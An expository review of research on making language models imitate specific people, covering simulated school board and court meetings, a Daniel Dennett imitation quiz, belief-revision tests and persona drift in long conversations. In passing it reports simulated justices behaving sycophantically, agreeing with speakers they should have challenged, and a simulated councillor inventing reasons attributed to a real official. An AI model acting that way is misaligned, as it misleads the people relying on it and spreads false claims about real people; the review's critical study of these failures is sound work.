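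The court is the smallest collection. A tenth of a meeting contains very few remarks. If each remark is 50 words long, it takes a minute and a half by the artificial clock, so a two-hour meeting has 80 remarks. Each tenth then has eight, or about one from each school board member.

A small change can also mean that the persona never resembled the target person. Prompted Llama with tags had an average change of only 0.01, but its attribution score over the whole meeting was 0.18, close to guessing.

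With fine-tuned models, the members often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that this is because almost every example they trained the models on began with earlier conversation, while a simulated meeting starts with none. After a dozen remarks, the context looks more like the training examples.

This is plausible, but the content of the meeting changes too. Meetings open with routine business such as roll calls, which many members could conduct in the same words. In one simulated board meeting, Paige calls the meeting to order, another member announces the moment of silence, and a third thanks everyone and asks whether to get started. It may be hard to identify the speaker of such lines with the classifier. Comparing the first and last tenths of the real meetings would show how much recognisability normally changes.

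The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these changes. A figure caption describes the numbers as early minus late, which would make a positive number a loss. The caption is probably wrong, because the text treats positive numbers as gains throughout and its explanation makes sense only if they are. If the caption were right, the prompted judges would have become more recognisable and many of the fine-tuned members less so.

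### A long meeting with a short memory

The models' context held only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a meeting, or roughly 770 words. Real Albemarle meetings in the collection average 18,570 words, so the context would hold about 4 per cent of a meeting that long. It would hold about 14 remarks of the board members' usual length, or two from each member.

The simulated member's identity persists because it is in the prompt and, after fine-tuning, in the weights, but the member's arguments do not persist. Suppose a board member says early on that she will oppose reopening the schools unless there are enough substitute teachers. If someone answers her concern 20 remarks later, her statement may no longer be in the model's context. The model could still produce a remark in her style, but it would have no record of her condition to compare the answer with.

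The comparison of first and last tenths therefore tests only whether a model can keep up a recognisable manner of speaking over many separate short stretches. A person deliberating also has to remember reasons, notice when an objection has already failed and keep earlier promises. Losing old text removes one possible source of drift, since a strange remark can't directly influence the conversation after it leaves the window. The results may therefore not carry over to models that see a whole conversation, for which researchers have measured drift separately.

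Adding times to the agenda helped with a different part of the problem, which was getting meetings to their decisions. Each agenda item had a start and end time, and every speaker stated the current time and item before talking. The share of agenda items that Llama's meetings covered rose from 0.47 to 0.95, and the rate at which they attempted a required vote rose from 0.09 to 0.59. Fine-tuning had raised Llama's vote attempts only to 0.30. Adding times is a simple change, but it doesn't help members keep track of what they have already said.

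In one printed excerpt, a simulated school board discusses safety during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each line is believable, but the board doesn't settle anything. One member asks what the main focus should be, and another asks how well the current precautions have worked. A third wants figures on infections among teachers, and a fourth asks whether people are catching the virus outside school. The reply is about families who were exposed over the holidays, and the next member asks whether that answered the question. After a few more remarks, Paige announces the next section, and the following speaker asks about substitute teachers.

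The fixed rotation makes this worse. In the real meetings the chair made half of the members' remarks, so he had many chances to return to an unanswered question. In the simulation he gets the same number of turns as everyone else.

### Sounding like a member and voting like one

At the end of a deliberation, a judge or councillor has to decide. Merrill and Srivastava measured whether each simulated member's vote was consistent with what that member had said earlier in the meeting, with GPT-5 as the judge. With tags, fine-tuning lowered this consistency in all three models:

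| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.889 | 0.701 |
| Llama | 0.925 | 0.740 |
| Qwen | 0.667 | 0.589 |

The models that sounded most like the members were less likely to vote in line with their own arguments. Fine-tuning on short passages may teach a model how someone talks without teaching it to keep track of a position. The short window may also matter, because a model can't base its vote on remarks that have dropped out of it.

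These figures are rough. The prompted models attempted a vote for only 10 to 13 per cent of the items that needed one, so their consistency scores are based on few votes. The standard error for fine-tuned GPT-OSS is 0.196. Without tags, fine-tuning slightly raised consistency in GPT-OSS, from 0.812 to 0.856, and slightly lowered it in Llama.

GPT-5 is also unreliable as a judge of this question. The researchers gave people 50 examples, each with a vote and up to three earlier remarks by the same speaker. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of these people in 71 per cent of the cases where a majority was clear. If GPT-5 and the human majority each independently answered "consistent" 80 per cent of the time, they would agree in 68 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

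Another measure is whether a speaker's reply addresses the question just asked. This is easier to judge, and GPT-5 agreed with the human majority 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the models with tags, the share of relevant replies rose from 0.483 to 0.804 for Qwen but fell from 0.831 to 0.664 for Llama. The abstract reports only the improvement.

The study checks whether simulated members vote consistently with their arguments, but it doesn't compare any simulated vote with a real one. A simulated judge who argues and votes for the appellant gets a perfect consistency score, even if the real judge would have upheld the conviction. The study's agendas would make a comparison with real votes difficult. The school board's agenda, for example, combines the return of young children to school during the pandemic with a policy on AI in classrooms, and the same board is unlikely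 to have voted on both.

Courts publish their decisions and boards record their votes, so researchers could test these simulations directly. They could train the models on meetings up to a certain date, give them the agenda and background papers for a later meeting, and compare each simulated member's vote with the real one. Divided votes would be the useful cases, because if a council approves nine out of ten motions unanimously, a program that always votes yes will score well without using any information about individual councillors.

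*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve, and scored the simulation on its decisions rather than on what the members said. Members played by language models read economic indicators and reports, debated the options and voted. The best version correctly predicted the decisions at 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75 per cent). Always predicting no change would have been right for nine of them. Some of the models' training data may also describe what the committee decided.

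That score has the opposite weakness, because a committee of accurate economic forecasters might predict the rate perfectly without resembling any real member. Like MAUVE, the score also pools the speakers, so it can't show whether any simulated member voted as the real one did. Someone who wants to know what a particular member would conclude needs that member's vote, and preferably the reasons for it.

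People's judgments of realism don't provide the missing evidence. Merrill and Srivastava showed workers four consecutive remarks and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated meeting. The workers recognised simulated excerpts 44.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, the rate was 60 per cent for GPT-OSS, whose speakers sounded more polished, 42 per cent for Qwen and 36 per cent for Llama.

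Four remarks are too few to show whether a member has forgotten an argument or contradicted a vote. The workers also didn't know the members, so they could judge only whether a line sounded like a council meeting, not like a particular councillor. Colleagues would be harder to convince, as would the expert judges researchers have asked to assess imitations of individual thinkers.

They also couldn't check the facts. In a simulated Waipā council meeting, one member says the council changed insurance brokers because the old one gave poor service after the pandemic. The agenda mentions the change but gives no reason. The model may have learned the reason from other meetings or invented it, and a reader can't tell which. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that realistic transcripts could spread misinformation, and here the invented speech would be attributed by name to a serving official.

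*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly what judgments of realism can miss. The study had models question lawyers as individual US Supreme Court justices, to help the lawyers rehearse. It used assistant-tuned models and material from 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Each model read the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and wrote what a named justice would say next. Some prompts added a description of the justice's judicial philosophy and politics. In another version, a model could search the case documents and look up the justice's past votes before responding.

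Human annotators often found the questions realistic, and together they covered most of the legal issues from the real arguments. But the coverage measure combined the questions of all nine simulated justices, with three attempts each, so it can't show whether any one of them raised the issues that the real justice would have.

The researchers also changed the lawyer's last statement to see whether the simulated justice would object. In one version the lawyer broke the rules of courtroom behaviour, in another the lawyer made political remarks that the justice was known to disagree with, and in a third the lawyer conceded the case and began to argue for the other side. One would expect a real justice to challenge all three. Zhang and colleagues found that the models were often sycophantic, going along with the speaker when they should have objected, and that they asked a narrower range of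 questions than the justices did. Simpler evaluations would have missed both faults. In a simulated deliberation, a sycophantic judge could change position whenever someone spoke confidently, and the transcript would make it look as if a good argument had persuaded the judge.

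## Imitating a thinker's reasoning: a philosopher, working scientists and people's own agents

To tell a real change of mind from sycophancy, researchers need to check a simulation's reasoning separately from its style and conclusions. Many tests of imitation instead check whether readers can tell the simulation from the real person, which is easier to test.

### Picking out the real Daniel Dennett

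In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness and whether machines could have minds. They also conditioned the model through simple document framing, with a prompt that gave an interviewer's question followed by Dennett's name and a colon.

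The researchers asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from GPT-3. They applied a rule about length to GPT-3's answers but did not pick the ones that sounded best. For each question, participants saw Dennett's answer with GPT-3's four and tried to identify his, so random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

| Participants | Number | Correct | Correct after allowing for guessing |
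|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 39% |
| Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 48% | 35% |
| Paid online participants | 98 | 24% | 5% |

The last column assumes that people either recognised the real answer or guessed at random. The researchers expected the experts to score 80 per cent. No expert got all ten right, and on two questions, about robots and free will, the experts chose one of GPT-3's answers more often than Dennett's.

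Dennett and GPT-3 each answered the question of whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. In one answer, some existing robots already have abilities that justify talking about their minds. In the other, smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Both answers sound like a witty philosopher of mind, but they disagree about existing machines, so a reader who judges by style could mistake GPT-3's position for Dennett's.

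GPT-3's typical answer was also less convincing than the experts' 51 per cent accuracy suggests. The experts' wrong choices were spread over four machine answers, so each machine answer received about 12 per cent of the choices on average. With perfect imitation, each of the five answers would have received 20 per cent. A simulated deliberation continues from whatever the model writes next, so the typical answer matters more than the best of four.

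GPT-3's scores are now out of date, but the experiment is still a useful comparison for prompting, because fine-tuning gave the model far more of Dennett's writing than a prompt could. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, while the training material ran to millions of words, so a prompt would have had to convey his way of thinking through a few examples in a page or two. Whole books now fit in a prompt, and in InterviewSim fine-tuning taught models a person's style but made them less accurate about facts, so prompting may now work better.

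Dennett had given permission for the experiment, and he commented on the results in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. He thought most of the machine answers were pretty good, but a few were nonsense or got his views and arguments plainly wrong. He said a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado."

His verdict is more informative than the quiz score because he could judge the content. But a person can endorse a conclusion without having reached it by the same reasoning, and nobody asked the model to defend an answer against an objection. Schwitzgebel told Vice that the experiment was not a Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He thought a better test would have someone who knows the weaknesses of chatbots talk to the model at length.

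### What fooling a judge rewards

A longer conversation wouldn't settle the matter if the judges were looking for the wrong thing. Kang and colleagues discuss a claim that language models pass the Turing test because, in one case, judges comparing a model with a person took the model for the human 70 per cent of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the figure would have been 50 per cent. They think the judges could tell the two apart quite well but mislabelled them.

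The reason is that people vary. Suppose Ruth Alder, the fictional retired judge, answers the same question on ten different days. Some answers will be warm and funny, and others stiff or muddled. A simulation that gives the warm, funny answer every time will beat her in most comparisons, although no real person is so consistent. Kang and colleagues would replace the evaluator in these comparisons with a classifier that compares a collection of real answers with a collection of simulated ones. The classifier would detect a simulation that repeated the same charming anecdote in all ten answers.

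They also want the classifier to focus more on how someone says something than on what they say, because manner reveals emotion and inner conflict. That may suit a simulated chatbot user, but for a simulated deliberator, content should generally matter more than manner. A simulated Ruth who hesitates convincingly is no use if she is weighing reasons the real Ruth would reject.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trace part of the problem to assistant tuning. People often prefer answers from an assistant that they wouldn't give themselves. In an idealised case where the model starts out matching human answers exactly, training it on human preferences moves it to

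$$p_P(y \mid x) \propto p_H(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $p_H$ is the distribution of answers $y$ that people give to a question $x$, and $r$ measures how much people like an answer. A larger $\beta$ makes the training follow those preferences less closely. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer briefly and 20 per cent thoroughly, and the preference for thorough answers multiplies their weight by four. The weights become 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4, so the trained model is thorough half the time. Yuan and colleagues call the distance between the human and model distributions the Turing-test gap, which is zero only if people like all the answers equally.

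They tested this on two small assistant-tuned models, using human answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange. When popular answers got extra weight in training, the models assigned lower probability to unseen human answers than when all answers were weighted equally. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning unequal weights at random had the same effect. By the same argument, they expect that rewarding models for correct reasoning also pulls them away from human answers. A model trained that way might silently correct a mistake that the real Ruth would make and then build on.

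Training directly on equally weighted human answers brought the models closest to people. But the target was still a population, and Yuan and colleagues note that a model can match a population without behaving like anyone in it. Suppose half of a population gives the liberal answer to all ten of a set of related questions, and the other half gives the conservative answer to all ten. A model that answers by coin toss would match the split on every question, but its ten answers would all fall on the same side only once in 512 attempts, while each real person's always do. The classifier that Kang and colleagues propose could detect this if it compared sets of linked answers from one speaker, but it would need many such sets from the target person.

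### Researchers who changed topic

One way to separate a person's reasoning from familiar material is to test the imitation on a new subject. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* with 217 artificial intelligence researchers, using papers on which each was the first author. They concentrated on 100 of the researchers, for whom doctoral students had identified the background, motivation, approach and solution in every introduction.

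They grouped each researcher's papers by topic and held back the most recent topic, typically about two years newer than the rest. A model read material from the earlier topics and then had to reason through a problem from the new one as that researcher would. GPT-5-nano, an assistant-tuned model, compared the result with the real paper and with the researcher's record, scoring it from 1 to 5 on several qualities. One was whether it followed the researcher's pattern of logic, such as a habit of turning hard problems into formal symbols. These are the scores for logic:

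| History supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 3.44 | 3.84 | 4.12 |
| Another researcher's | 2.73 | 3.26 | 3.64 | 4.00 |
| The researcher's own, earlier topics | 2.98 | 3.45 | 3.81 | 4.14 |
| The researcher's own, new topic | 3.41 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 4.34 |
| The real answer | 3.55 | 4.08 | 4.15 | 4.48 |

(The models seem to have been assistant-tuned. Gu and colleagues label the first row "base model", but they mean a model without any history.)

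On logic, every model scored within 0.03 points of its no-history result (first row) when given the researcher's own history. A stranger's history made the answers worse, perhaps by pulling them towards an irrelevant subject, and that accounts for nearly all of the difference between the second and third rows. This undermines Gu and colleagues' conclusion that models can imitate a researcher's behaviour, which they base on that difference. The swap tests proposed earlier for Ruth's letters and life story therefore need a third condition in which the model gets no personal material, because a harmful replacement can otherwise make useless material look helpful.

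Papers from the new topic raised the scores, but they also showed the model which methods the researcher was using at the time. Gu and colleagues take the drop from the fourth row to the third as a sign that models don't carry a way of thinking from one subject to another. They are probably right, although a researcher's habits may also change when they enter a new field.

Three doctoral students also rated samples of the output. When GPT-5.1 had the earlier papers, the students judged that it had transferred the researcher's way of thinking in 2 per cent of cases. In 51 per cent it had only imitated the earlier research, for instance by reusing a method, and in 38 per cent it had tried to go further and failed. The students agreed with one another only moderately. They also don't seem to have rated the researchers' real introductions, so it's unclear how often those would have been judged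 to show the researcher's way of thinking.

The automatic scores have a related weakness, which is that the judge may have rewarded explicit, well-organised reasoning whether or not it resembled the researcher's. A general instruction based on theories of cognition raised Qwen's logic score from 3.45 to 3.97, as much as papers from the new topic had, even though it contained no information about how any particular researcher thinks. The instruction may also have helped Qwen make better use of the papers.

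Fine-tuning again improved the wording more than the reasoning. Gu and colleagues trained one Qwen model on all the researchers, with a profile to identify each. Its vocabulary overlap with the real papers rose from 22 to 27 per cent on one measure, but its logic score fell from 3.45 to 2.59. When they trained a separate model for each researcher, the logic score barely changed.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty in learning reasoning from publications. An introduction is a finished argument that colleagues and reviewers have helped to shape, and it may leave out the accident or dead end that led to the idea. Ruth's published judgments would have the same gap, unlike notes she wrote before making up her mind.

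### Agents that their owners approved of

Ruth may be able to judge whether a simulation reasons like her, even if outsiders can't. Leike suggested asking participants to rate imitations of themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) went further and had 12 people in the United Kingdom help build their own agents, which answered questions about household energy.

An assistant-tuned GPT-5 turned each person's survey answers into a description of their values, personality, home and attitudes. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three test scenarios and compared the agent's answers with their own. If the answers differed badly, the participant's explanation was added to the description and the agent tried again. Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered a new set of scenarios.

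Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The results on the new scenarios were less favourable. Individual agents ranged from almost never favouring the same side as their person to always doing so. The agents always chose a side, while people sometimes chose neither. The agents were also more alike than the people and gave stronger opinions. They did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed with one another, and knowing the individual matters least on those questions.

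In one case the agent gave much the same reason as the participant but reached the opposite decision. The proposal was a social tariff, which gives struggling households cheaper energy. The participant opposed it because, without a fail-safe, a sick child might be unable to keep warm. The agent also cited the need to protect vulnerable people, but it supported the proposal on the condition that strong safeguards were added. Comparing only the considerations each one mentioned would have shown a good match, so a test of reasoning also has to measure how much weight each consideration gets.

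In a disagreement of the opposite kind, a participant had opposed social tariffs in the interview, and the agent's description recorded this. When the subject came up again, the agent cited the recorded preference and opposed the new proposal, but the participant was now neutral. A sample of 12 people is too small to show how common either kind of disagreement is. Fell also points out that people often have no settled view on such unfamiliar topics, so some disagreement is to be expected even from a good simulation.

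The participants' approval was weak evidence for several reasons. They had watched the agent improve on a few scenarios but never saw its results on the new ones. They may also have liked flattering or vague descriptions, much as people find horoscopes accurate. Some also shifted their views towards the agent's. One participant objected to automatic control of appliances, but after reading the agent's answer decided that the real objection was to control by an outside company. That could be a helpful clarification, but it increases agreement between participant and agent without making the agent a better imitation. Anyone asking Ruth to assess her simulation should therefore record her own answer before she sees the simulated one.

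### Changing one premise

It can be hard to tell a reason that supports a person's conclusion from one they merely mention until the reason is challenged. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) proposes that a faithful simulation of reasoning should have causal, compositional and revisable beliefs. The simulated person should reason about causes and consequences, reuse the same patterns of thought across problems, and revise earlier assumptions when new information contradicts them. Revisability is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher can supply the new information and watch what changes.

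*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test for individuals. Its final dataset covers 54 people who discussed healthcare, surveillance or zoning with an interviewing chatbot. In a separate questionnaire, participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then considered a change, such as keeping surveillance camera footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem, and rated the policy and the reasons again. Models had to predict the new ratings.

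A prediction counted as correct if it came within two points on the longer scale or one point on the shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 68.6 per cent. These are the figures for GPT-4o, another assistant-tuned model, with three reference points:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the person's own material on the same topic | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, the person's own material on another topic | 44.6% |
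| GPT-4o, another participant's material on the same topic | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 43.1% |
| Most common answer | 58.2% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 85.7% |

On the score used for the two-hour interviews, GPT-4o closed 18 per cent of the gap between guessing the most common answer and the ceiling set by people's retests, and Claude closed 38 per cent. Only 13 people supplied usable retests, so the ceiling is approximate. Someone's reasoning about surveillance barely helped predict how they would respond to new facts about zoning, which fits the result for researchers who changed topic.

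GPT-4o may have reached even 63.1 per cent with little understanding of how the person updates. Its material on the same topic included survey answers, and a model that repeated someone's earlier rating would be right whenever the person moved by two points or less on the longer scale. Li and colleagues do not include this rule among their baselines. The models tended to predict no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49 per cent of the time, although its accuracy on the direction of change was 89 per cent.

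Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its starting level as the researchers increased the context from five questions and answers to the full interview. People often gave their decisive reasons early, and later exchanges added detail that didn't change the prediction.

Models that play a person in conversation can have the opposite fault. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people over four turns and asked the people how much they agreed after every message. About half of those whose responses they analysed barely changed their level of agreement. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then went partly back.

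The researchers then replaced the people with assistant-tuned models told to play them, and compared GPT-5 with a program that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. On average, repetition changed the simulated people's beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, the simulated person's belief score went from 0.03 to 0.92 after repetition and stayed at 0.03 after real arguments. This result may differ from *HugAgent*'s because the tasks differ. A model predicting ratings from outside can fall back on the person's earlier view, while a model in a conversation is under pressure to agree.

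As an alternative, Moore and colleagues built a simulator that keeps the beliefs outside the language model. It uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to represent a claim such as "social media are making people stupid" and a few supporting beliefs, such as that short videos reduce attention span. One model splits each message into separate points. Each point raises or lowers the beliefs it concerns, and a model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. The simulator's beliefs changed less in response to repetition than to arguments. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the simpler simulators, though such a rating has all the problems of relying on a judge in a Turing test.

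Their more demanding check used 76 people who had rated the supporting beliefs as well as the main claim, before and after the conversation. For comparison, the researchers also predicted each person's ratings from those of another participant who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the simpler simulators and 0.151 for the other participant. The differences are too small to favour any simulator, and Moore and colleagues treat them as a pilot result. Another participant is also a weak baseline, because one person's reactions are noisy and an average will usually come closer.

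These two studies supply most of what a test for Ruth would need. In the earlier example, Ruth opposed the death penalty because of wrongful convictions, and her brother because the state should never kill. Before the test, Ruth rates both premises and her opposition from 0 to 10. She then reads a new argument that wrongful convictions have become almost impossible, and rates everything again. Several simulations do the same without seeing her ratings. The numbers here are invented:

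| | Courts convict innocent people | The state should never kill | Opposition to the death penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 4 | |
| Simulation A | 9 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 8 | 0.6 |
| Simulation B | 9 → 9 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 4 | 0.4 |
| Simulation C | 9 → 3 | 2 → 8 | 8 → 8 | 0 |

Simulation A accepts the new fact but keeps its conclusion, so the conclusion didn't depend on the premise. Simulation B reaches Ruth's verdict without changing the belief that led her there, and would get a perfect score on a test that checked only verdicts. Simulation C defends its old position with a new principle. Real people do this too, and C would have been the faithful simulation if Ruth had done the same.

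The score compares the simulated changes with hers:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \left|\Delta_j^{\text{sim}} - \Delta_j^{\text{Ruth}}\right|}{\sum_j \left|\Delta_j^{\text{Ruth}}\right|},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in rating $j$. A perfect match scores 1 and a simulation that never changes its mind scores 0, so a model can't do well by repeating her old answers. When Ruth herself doesn't move, the formula fails and the right result is simply no change.

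The test should therefore include arguments that shouldn't change Ruth's mind, such as a bare assertion repeated four times or a sound objection to a premise she doesn't hold. Researchers should also cover several topics, some of them far from anything in the prompt, and run the simulation more than once for each. The retest is difficult because an argument is new to Ruth only once. Researchers could instead give her a second argument that attacks the same premise with different evidence, and use the difference between her two reactions as a rough guide to how closely any simulation could match her.

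Ratings are limited because people may invent reasons after the fact, and asking Ruth to list her premises may make her more consistent than usual. She could therefore explain her thinking in her own words before rating the premises. A base model could take the same test. Given a letter to Ruth that sets out the new argument, it would write her reply, then her answers to an interviewer about what she now believes.

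## What happens to a persona over a long conversation

Checking whether a simulation of Ruth Alder responds to one new argument as she would is a short test. A deliberation could contain hundreds of arguments, and towards the end the model would be continuing a text that it had mostly written itself. Researchers have followed personas through conversations of eight to more than a hundred rounds. Nearly all of them used assistant-tuned models, and most of the personas were fictional characters, types of people or simple instructions. Their results give a good idea of how a simulation might stop responding as Ruth would, but a much poorer idea of how quickly this would happen with a base model.

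### The opening loses influence

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to reply only in French or to be very happy. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a question that tested the instruction. A short program then scored the reply, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an assistant-tuned model, the chatbots followed their instructions markedly less within eight rounds.

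Li and colleagues looked for the cause in attention, the weight a network puts on each earlier fragment of text when it predicts the next one. In the part of a smaller Llama 2 model that they plotted, the opening's share of attention stayed roughly constant while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. If the longer text were simply diluting the opening, the share would have shrunk a little with every new fragment. Li and colleagues note that a model continuing a single document is in the same position as a chatbot in the middle of a reply. That would be a reason to have Ruth write in a notebook instead of talking to an interviewer. It's a weak reason for now, because the plot covers one component of one model in 12 conversations, and the link between attention and drift is only a hypothesis.

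### Generic sentences become evidence for a generic speaker

In the mixture formula, the model's own sentences count as evidence about the author, just as the prompt does. By the same arithmetic as before, 73 sentences that each favour a generic retired judge by only 1.1 to 1 are enough to bring odds of 1,000 to 1 in Ruth's favour back to even. All of these sentences can be in character. For example, Ruth might well write that judges should be accountable, as might any other judge.

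A model that followed the formula exactly wouldn't slide towards the generic judge on average. If it gave Ruth a probability of 90 per cent, it would write as Ruth nine times in ten, and the rises and falls in her probability would cancel out. Each run would gradually settle on one author, who would be Ruth in 90 per cent of runs. A steady slide therefore suggests a flaw. The network may be better at recognising Ruth's writing than at producing it, or the program that draws each fragment may favour the most probable ones, which tend to be those any judge would write.

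### The other speaker pulls the persona along

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the chatbots also began to follow the instruction given to their partner. This suggests that a simulated Ruth who talked long enough with a constantly cheerful interviewer might become cheerful herself.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) measured this pull in 20-turn debates between assistant-tuned models on 20 controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself and embedded the replies. After they subtracted each topic's average, each model's final replies occupied a separate region of the embedding space. When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself.

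Some models moved toward their partners more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ended where it would have after talking with a copy of itself, and 1 means it ended where its partner would have, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

If Ruth deliberates with simulated opponents, her conclusions could therefore depend on which model plays them, even if the arguments are the same. Researchers could check this by repeating the deliberation with several different models as the opponents.

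### Tuned models go back to being the assistant

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven tuned models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking about their favourite book, for example. In others, the user wanted practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. To see how the answers changed as a conversation grew, the researchers cut each one at ten points and asked the same test questions each time, with everything before the cut as context.

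The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, more quickly in the practical conversations. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers became less like the character's and more like those the same model gave when it had no character to play. The number of word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers fell by 41 per cent. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. This happened even though every conversation was well within the model's context window.

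A deliberation is more like the practical conversations, since most of it is about the problem rather than Ruth. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests as the conversations went on, so a simulated judge might decline to discuss the details of a murder late in a deliberation.

Tuned models can also leave a role almost immediately. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Microsoft researchers had models play a user who has asked a chatbot a multiple-choice question. The chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed help would be unlikely to know it, but prompted tuned models tried to answer in 20 to 61 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o did so most often. Models fine-tuned to play users tried in only 2 to 9 per cent. This was only the user's second message, so the length of the conversation can't explain the failure. A model simulating Ruth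 may likewise answer as the assistant as soon as another speaker asks her for help.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a persona shifts inside a model, though it covers only the Assistant. It followed three tuned models along the direction, mentioned earlier, that tracks how Assistant-like a speaker is. This direction is a model's average internal activity as the default Assistant minus its average in many other roles. Other models acted as users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tuned models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, and moved furthest away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

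These models were not imitating anyone, so the study measures how a model drifts away from the Assistant persona, not from a human one. Moving away from the Assistant could even improve a simulation of Ruth. But it could also fail to bring the model closer to her, since pushing the models far in that direction often made them write mystical, theatrical prose.

The study is more useful for showing that requests for limited tasks, technical explanations and edits keep the model in the Assistant persona. Asking Ruth to list the main objections to electing judges would be such a request. A question about which sentence she most regrets handing down would fall outside these categories, and it might also reveal more about how she thinks.

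### Telling drift from a change of mind

Ruth should be able to change her mind, and most measures of drift would count it against her. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, put the same questions to a simulated person before a conversation and again at later turns. If $E$ is the embedding model, $A_0$ the first answer and $A_t$ the answer at turn $t$, the drift is

$$\text{drift}(t) = 1 - \cos\big(E(A_0),\, E(A_t)\big).$$

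Identical answers give a drift of 0. If the cosine similarity between the two answers is 0.8, the drift is 0.2.

If Ruth gives up her opposition to the death penalty after hearing a good argument, this number rises just as it would if the model had started imitating someone else. It may also barely change after an important reversal, because two answers on the same subject in the same style can have similar embeddings even if they reach opposite conclusions.

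Comparing a speaker's lines with one another is no more reliable. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this measure on three tuned models in conversations of increasing length. The researchers suspected that it was hiding a decline, because lines that have drifted tend to agree with each other. They found it more reliable to compare each line with the original description.

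Ko and Geiping tracked opinions by having debaters rate their views on the topic from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire after every turn. Several models moved towards neutrality whichever side they had been arguing. GPT models that began as opponents sometimes ended up more supportive, while Grok kept an extreme position throughout. In debates without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of support. A debater who softens may therefore have met a good argument, or the model may be returning to the opinion it usually expresses. No people took part in the same debates, so we can't know how much movement would have been reasonable.

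For Ruth's persona, researchers could run the deliberation twice, once with the new evidence about wrongful convictions and once with an equally long conversation about her garden instead. If the persona's opposition weakens as much after the gardening conversation, the change is drift. If it weakens only after the evidence, it may be a real change of mind, though only Ruth's own reaction to the evidence can show whether it's the right one.

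The researchers should also check that views and traits the evidence doesn't bear on stay the same. Learning that courts now convict almost no innocent people might change Ruth's view of the death penalty, but it shouldn't change her view of electing judges or make her less blunt.

### Reminders and other remedies

An obvious remedy is to remind the model who it is supposed to imitate. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four recent tuned models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with moderate or severe ADHD who were telling a friend about their day at school. Every four turns, four models rated 18 symptoms from what the student had just said, giving a total between 0 and 54.

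Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the program repeated the whole description of the student or added a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. It did this on a fixed schedule or only when the symptom score had moved too far from its starting level. In the last version, a separate model compared the current ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

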